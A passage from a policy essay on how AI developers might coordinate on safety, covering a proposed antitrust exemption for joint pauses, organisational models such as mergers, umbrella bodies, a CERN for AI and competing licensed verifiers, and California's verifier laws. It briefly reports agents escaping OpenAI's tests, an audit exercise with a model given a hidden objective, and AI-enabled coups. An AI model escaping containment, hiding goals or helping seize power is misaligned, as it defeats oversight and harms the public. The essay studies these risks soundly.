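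Before a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limits. If somebody sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement serving any other aim. That could be difficult for a company if the pause would also protect its lead over rivals. A false safety excuse like the one the American carmakers allegedly gave for withholding a pollution control should fail this test.

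The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, if American companies paused while a Chinese developer caught up, an administration that opposed slowing down could argue that the pause had made a Chinese AI weapon more likely.

The bill bars companies from fixing prices, dividing markets, organising boycotts or monopolising, but this prohibition applies only to the exemption for exchanging information. The senators' announcement describes it as if it covered the whole bill. If two developers agreed that one would not release biology models and the other would not release hacking tools, they would be dividing a market, but they could present the agreement as a limit on deployment. They would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. Congress could remove the ambiguity by applying the prohibition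 to both exemptions.

Companies could begin a delay without the Justice Department's approval, and the bill does not limit how long a delay could last. It also keeps the companies' notices secret from the public, so customers and smaller developers might not learn why a product was late. Felstead recommended review, transparency and a time limit for any permission to restrict output; the bill provides some review but not the other two. Congress could require each delay to end after, say, 90 days unless the companies filed a new notice, and could require the notices to be published once the danger had passed.

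An earlier House amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would have denied protection if either the Attorney General or the FTC found that companies were not acting in good faith. The Senate bill gives the FTC no such role. This removes one possible source of delay but also leaves out the agency whose chairman was most openly sceptical.

The bill's supporters include members of both parties, Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Members of both parties also sponsored a House version, which AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists as introduced on the same day as the Senate bill.

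Reports conflict on what happened next. In September, NDTV Profit cited an unnamed person who said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption may not have survived. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the exemption had not become law that way. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

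### Does the law deter cooperation, or does uncertainty?

Anthropic told a US agency in 2024 that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that companies may avoid a lawful project because they fear the cost of defending it. This is plausible for a large company, since a lawsuit can take years and expose embarrassing internal documents even if the company wins.

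Yet developers began to cooperate more after the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The FMF's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer, and in 2026 the two companies and Google started to plan SAFA. Legal uncertainty evidently did not prevent this cooperation, though it may have limited it by discouraging companies from sharing unreleased models. They would have had commercial reasons to protect those models anyway.

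Some companies may even find the legal uncertainty convenient, because a developer that doesn't want to report an accident can cite antitrust law and sound responsible. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk.

Competition law itself is a real obstacle to an agreement to slow down. The agencies could explain more clearly what a lawful pause would have to look like, but they can't bind a court or prevent a private lawsuit. Congress would have to change the law or order the pause itself. Even an exemption would leave other legal risks. Holland & Knight note that a pacing agreement also raises questions about trade secrets, liability, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

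Developers could find out with little effort how much uncertainty about antitrust law matters by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan, such as having a shared evaluator test their unreleased models and warn all of them about any dangerous behaviour. If the Department approved the plan, what they did next would show whether the uncertainty had been holding them back.

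## Merger, umbrella body, public laboratory or competing verifiers

Even with clearer competition law, developers would have to choose what kind of organisation to build. Four arrangements have serious supporters, and they differ most in what someone can do about a decision they dislike.

| Arrangement | Who funds it | Who decides | What a dissatisfied member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged nonprofit | Members and donors, through one budget | One board | Argue inside it, or leave all of it |
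| Umbrella body | Members, who pay the host and the projects they choose | The host's board for shared services; each project's own board for its work | Leave one project and stay in the others |
| Public laboratory | Governments | Member states | A state can withdraw; a company has no vote |
| Competing verifiers | Developers, through fees | Government grants licences; verifiers choose methods | Switch to another verifier |

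### How two Linux groups became one

Linux is a free operating system that programmers at many companies develop together. Two nonprofits began supporting it in 2000. Open Source Development Labs (OSDL) ran test laboratories and paid Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, to work on it full time. The Free Standards Group maintained the Linux Standard Base, a specification meant to let one program run on many versions of Linux.

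The Free Standards Group and OSDL depended on each other's work but were also rivals. LinuxDevices' *Top Linux foundations merge* (2007) explains that OSDL required products to meet the Free Standards Group's standard before it would register them under some of its own specifications. By the end of 2006, OSDL's chief executive had left and the group had laid off about a third of its staff.

In January 2007 both boards voted to merge. The two groups pooled their memberships, and the merger was approved in February, according to Stoughton (2007) in *Liaison Report*. The new Linux Foundation took most of its executive staff, including its director, Jim Zemlin, from the Free Standards Group. Zemlin told Babcock (2007), in *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel*, that the two groups had overlapping sponsors and goals. Companies such as IBM and Intel now paid one organisation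 instead of two, and they wanted Linux to compete better with Microsoft's Windows.

The merger was easy partly because it did not change how Linux was developed. Neither group had directed the engineering, so nobody had to choose between rival technical teams, and Torvalds kept deciding which changes to accept. A company that disliked the new foundation could stop paying and still use all of Linux, whereas a developer that left a merged AI safety body would lose the other members' confidential warnings, which it could not get elsewhere.

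The Linux Foundation now has more than 1,000 corporate members, but much of that growth came from projects it took on later. The Linux Standard Base did less well, and its last version came out in 2015. Byfield had reported in *FSG and OSDL to merge; form Linux Foundation* that the new body would continue the work of both predecessors "for now". The merger may not have caused the standard's decline, since software makers had found other ways to make programs portable. But an organisation that loses its own board also loses the people whose job was to defend its main project.

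### Merging three AI nonprofits

Suppose the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), Partnership on AI (PAI) and MLCommons tried the same thing.

| | What would fit | What would clash |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | MLCommons' engineers could build tests that the FMF now pays others to build | PAI's staff mostly study AI's effects on society and could not replace either group |
| Mandates | All three want better evidence about how models behave | One budget would have to cover both bioweapons and biased hiring software |
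| Members | Google, Microsoft and Meta belong to all three | The FMF's warnings are for six companies, while the other two bodies have more than 200 members and partners |
| Boards | All three have company people on their boards | Companies fill the FMF's board but share PAI's equally with nonprofits |
| Legal form | The FMF is a trade association, and MLCommons appears to be one too | PAI is a charity |

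The FMF and MLCommons are the best match. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, uses more than 24,000 prompts to test how chatbots respond to 12 kinds of hazard, including weapons of mass destruction, which the FMF also works on. But MLCommons' founding members included the Chinese company Alibaba, and the FMF's American members have used their private channel to share information about Chinese copying of their models. They would be very unlikely to open that channel to MLCommons' whole membership. The two bodies could build tests together, which needs only a joint project, and keep the warnings shared on the FMF's channel separate.

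Adding PAI would be much harder. A charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes, so PAI could not simply hand its money to a trade association. Its donors might also leave. Companies supply all of the FMF's $3 million a year and 53% of PAI's income. If PAI's income were $6 million, companies would supply 69% of the combined budget, so foundations that gave to PAI because of its balance would have less reason to continue.

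The savings would probably be small. If each of the three bodies spends $600,000 a year on accounts, lawyers and offices, and a merged body would spend $900,000, merging would save $900,000 a year. If the merger cost $1.5 million in legal fees, severance pay and new computer systems, it would take 20 months to pay for itself. OSDL and the Free Standards Group had similar sponsors and one commercial opponent, whereas these three bodies share several sponsors but have no common purpose specific enough to settle budget arguments.

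### What research on nonprofit mergers finds

*Mergers as a Strategy for Success* (Haider, Cooper and Maktoufi, 2016) examined 25 nonprofit mergers in the Chicago area. In 88% of them, both organisations reported that they were better off afterwards. In 80%, the partners had already worked together, which suggests that a joint project is a sensible trial before a merger.

The 88% figure comes from the organisations' own accounts. People who have led a merger have good reason to call it a success, and those who lost their jobs are harder to find. The sample also leaves out mergers that collapsed during negotiations. David La Piana, a consultant who has worked on many such mergers, warned in *Merging Wisely* (2010) that they often save less money than their supporters expect.

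Hospitals, many of which are nonprofits in the United States, provide a stricter test because outsiders can measure patient outcomes. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 acquired hospitals with nearly 2,000 others. Patients' experience became slightly worse at the acquired hospitals, and rates of death and readmission did not clearly change. A hospital differs greatly from a small policy group, but the study shows why the founders of a merged AI body should choose some measures of success in advance. For instance, they could record how long a warning takes to reach every member, or how many of the body's tests developers use.

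### One host for separate projects

The Linux Foundation has since become an umbrella body. It provides lawyers, accounting, events and a neutral legal owner for the projects it hosts, which keep their own members and rules. One of them, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, looks after Kubernetes, a program for running software across many computers. Its governing board, mostly people from member companies, controls the budget, and a separate technical committee makes the engineering decisions.

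An umbrella body can take in a whole organisation without merging its projects. The Open Networking Foundation, which developed software for telephone and data networks, joined the Linux Foundation in December 2023 and dissolved. Three of its projects continued there under their own names.

The same arrangement would avoid most of the clashes in the table above. The FMF could keep its six-member exchange of warnings, MLCommons could keep its open benchmark groups, and the two could share an office. A company could leave one project and stay in the others. Separate boards would also make it easier to keep legally risky subjects, such as the pace of development, out of meetings about test software. PAI could join through a charitable arm like the AI Alliance's.

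However, an umbrella body does little to prevent duplicated work, because the host normally has no power to stop two projects from writing the same guidance. The host could require each project to publish its plans before starting a new standard and to explain why an existing one is inadequate. Without such a rule, the host has a reason to welcome duplicates, since every project brings in fees.

The host can also come to favour its largest funders. In 2016, the Linux Foundation changed its bylaws so that individual supporters could no longer elect directors to its board. Funders' influence matters less for software that anyone can copy than it would for safety research, where the public depends on the host to publish unwelcome results. An AI umbrella body would need rules like the Health Effects Institute's for any project that judges its members' products.

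### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a publicly governed AI laboratory. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because few of them could afford a large particle accelerator alone. Member states pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. States can leave, as Yugoslavia did in 1961 and Spain did in 1969, both largely because of the cost. Spain returned in 1983.

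The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017. Later proposals use the same comparison but would pool very different things:

- **Safety research.** Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models.
- **A European frontier developer.** The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed in 2024 a laboratory that would build advanced models as well as study their safety, at a cost of roughly €30–35 billion over its first three years.
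- **All of the most advanced development.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium*, propose one secure international laboratory, with a ban on comparable work anywhere else.

The comparison with CERN suits safety research best. Physicists there share a collider without having to agree with one another. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built their own detectors on it and independently found the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, in 2012. An AI laboratory could likewise buy one large computing cluster and let rival teams use it, which would preserve the variety of approaches that a merger tends to destroy.

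The comparison with CERN is weaker for research that must stay secret. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A laboratory that studied how models help with bioweapons could not publish everything. It would also depend on companies for its most important instrument, the frontier models worth studying, unless it trained its own. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the developers who most need them.

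A treaty laboratory would also be slow to start. CERN's first accelerator began operating in 1957, three years after the laboratory's founding. An AI laboratory could rent computers in the meantime, but agreeing on members, voting and security would take time too.

### Should there be only one Western project?

Of these arrangements, only a laboratory that took over all frontier development would reduce the number of developers in the race. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined a version of this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They weighed its effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and concluded that centralising would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

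A single project would end the competition between American companies, but it might also convince China that the United States was running a national programme to dominate it. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, these effects could nearly cancel out. With five teams, enmity of 0.5 and all capabilities known, the average risk of disaster is 45%. Reducing the field to two teams lowers it to 23%, but if the merger also turned a commercial rivalry into a bitter national one, raising enmity to 1, the risk would be 42%.

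Security has a similar trade-off. A government could concentrate its best defenders on one site instead of six, and thieves would have fewer weak companies to choose from. But a single national project would be a more valuable target, and a single successful theft would take the West's most advanced model.

The argument that a merger would concentrate power is harder to answer. When several companies have comparable systems, customers can switch suppliers, researchers who object to an order can work for a rival, and each company's model can help expose what another is doing. Whoever controls a single project has no rival of similar strength. Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could also remove an old protection against tyranny, because a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with machines no longer needs their cooperation.

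Supporters reply that a few private companies already hold a lot of unaccountable power, and that a public project would at least answer to elected governments. That accountability depends on who gets to vote. One state, one vote works at CERN because no member dominates particle physics, but the United States is unlikely to give a small country an equal say over its leading AI companies. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar consider an alternative based on the satellite consortium founded in 1964, which allocated votes by investment. The United States began with about 61%, and its share fell as other countries used the satellites more. The United States might accept such terms more readily than equal votes, but they would initially leave the balance of power almost unchanged.

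Merging safety research carries much less of this danger, because a laboratory that only tests and studies models does not give its directors a large AI workforce. Proposals for a CERN for AI should therefore state whether the laboratory would train frontier models and whether others could still train them.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

The fourth arrangement deliberately uses several bodies instead of one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government requires each AI company to hire a private regulator, which may be a business or a nonprofit. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses only regulators whose methods achieve them. The private regulators choose the methods and compete for customers.

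Hadfield and Clark think governments can't develop testing technology as fast as companies develop AI. They argue that competition among verifiers would give investors a reason to fund better tests. They also object to letting industry standards bodies choose the goals. Boiler standards have an agreed goal, preventing explosions, but people disagree about what counts as fair treatment by a machine, so Hadfield and Clark want someone accountable to voters to decide.

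The system could also work across borders. In one example, seven regulators check facial recognition systems by different methods, and each country licenses the ones it trusts. A company that chooses a regulator licensed in three countries can sell in all three, without those countries having to agree on a single standard.

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, set out a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer can join a licensed private body, which writes safety standards and audits the developer every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also remains liable for its own use of a model, so the protection would probably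 not have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

Ball worries as much about pressure on a single regulator as about its mistakes. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby it to protect their jobs from AI. With several private bodies, a group that captured one would still have to deal with the rest. As with research bodies, though, having several offers little protection if they all depend on the same few customers.

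### Shopping for the easiest verifier

Developers' freedom to switch verifiers is also the main danger. Suppose three verifiers charge the same fee and fail 30%, 20% and 5% of the models they test. A developer in a hurry will choose the one that fails 5%. The two stricter verifiers then lose business until they relax their tests.

Competing verifiers have a precedent in American banking, where banks could choose between several regulators, some of which were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised. In March 2007, Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many people considered lenient. The same office supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, which both failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office.

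*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal supervisors who take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. The comparison was fair because the banks could not choose which supervisor came next. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would not compete on quality, because any that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. That works when failures are common enough to count, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. If a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a lenient one's have 2%, the strict verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the lenient one has 82%. A government could not tell them apart from their records. For bioweapons risk, Hadfield and Clark therefore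 suggest that an expert group should at first judge each verifier's methods.

Under Ball's remedy, if a government commission revokes a negligent verifier's licence, every developer that used it loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million to a careful developer, and a lenient verifier would save it $20 million. If there is a 5% chance that another client's accident will lead to the verifier losing its licence, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it still uses the lenient verifier. At 15%, the expected loss is $30 million, which is more than the developer would save, so it avoids that verifier.

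But the commission might not dare to use this power. After a criminal conviction destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, four large firms were left to audit most of America's biggest companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three. About half a dozen frontier developers may support only two or three verifiers. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each verifier's share of the market, which would help keep at least one alternative available.

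Governments can also change how they pay verifiers. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, warns against rewarding verifiers only when they catch a company behaving unsafely. Companies would learn to be careful exactly when their verifier was watching, so a good verifier would catch nobody and earn nothing. The study instead recommends paying each verifier unless the government discovers that the verifier missed something it should have caught.

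The most convincing evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories cut their pollution.

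Random assignment and a common pool would be easy to copy in AI. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because no simple instrument measures deception in a model. A government could instead give every verifier a model with a hidden fault that the government already knows about. Anthropic researchers tried this with four teams in March 2025. Three found the model's hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings or training data. Such tests could help a government judge which verifiers are competent and how much access they need.

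These remedies also reduce the competition the system was supposed to create. If the state assigns verifiers, developers can no longer choose the one that does the same job faster and more cheaply. The state could instead make verifiers compete by assigning more work to those that find the most planted faults.

### California's two laws

In September 2026, California became the first state to write such verifiers into law, with SB 813. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization" and how to suspend one that misbehaves.

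The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one gets little legal benefit, because a court may consider an audit but need not accept its conclusion. An earlier version seems to have offered certified developers more protection from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Without Ball's reward or Hadfield and Clark's obligation, verifiers may have few customers. The small legal benefit at least gives developers little reason to look for a lenient verifier.

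The law also sets no common standard for verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could both have the state's approval while testing for different things. In July, the bill still included a state commission that would write two levels of safety standard, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every use of AI. Lawmakers dropped the commission and kept working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

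A companion law, AB 1405, governs auditors more generally. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

The rules on independence could have been stricter. SB 813 lets developers pay verifiers market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. A verifier could still favor a developer in the hope of another contract the next year. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

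Registration could also favour large firms. State officials expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 25 auditors had to cover the lower figure through fees, each would pay $200,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford this fee far more easily than a research group with 20 employees, so the market would have fewer verifiers.

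Other laws may create the demand for verifiers that California's do not. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits by licensed verifiers twice a year. Anthropic has also circulated a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including California's.

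The policy framework behind Anthropic's bill suggests paying evaluators from public or pooled funds, which is close to what worked in Gujarat. California's agency could take similar steps before 2028 by approving only verifiers that run a common set of core tests and examine models with planted faults. Developers could also agree to let the agency choose which approved verifier examines them.
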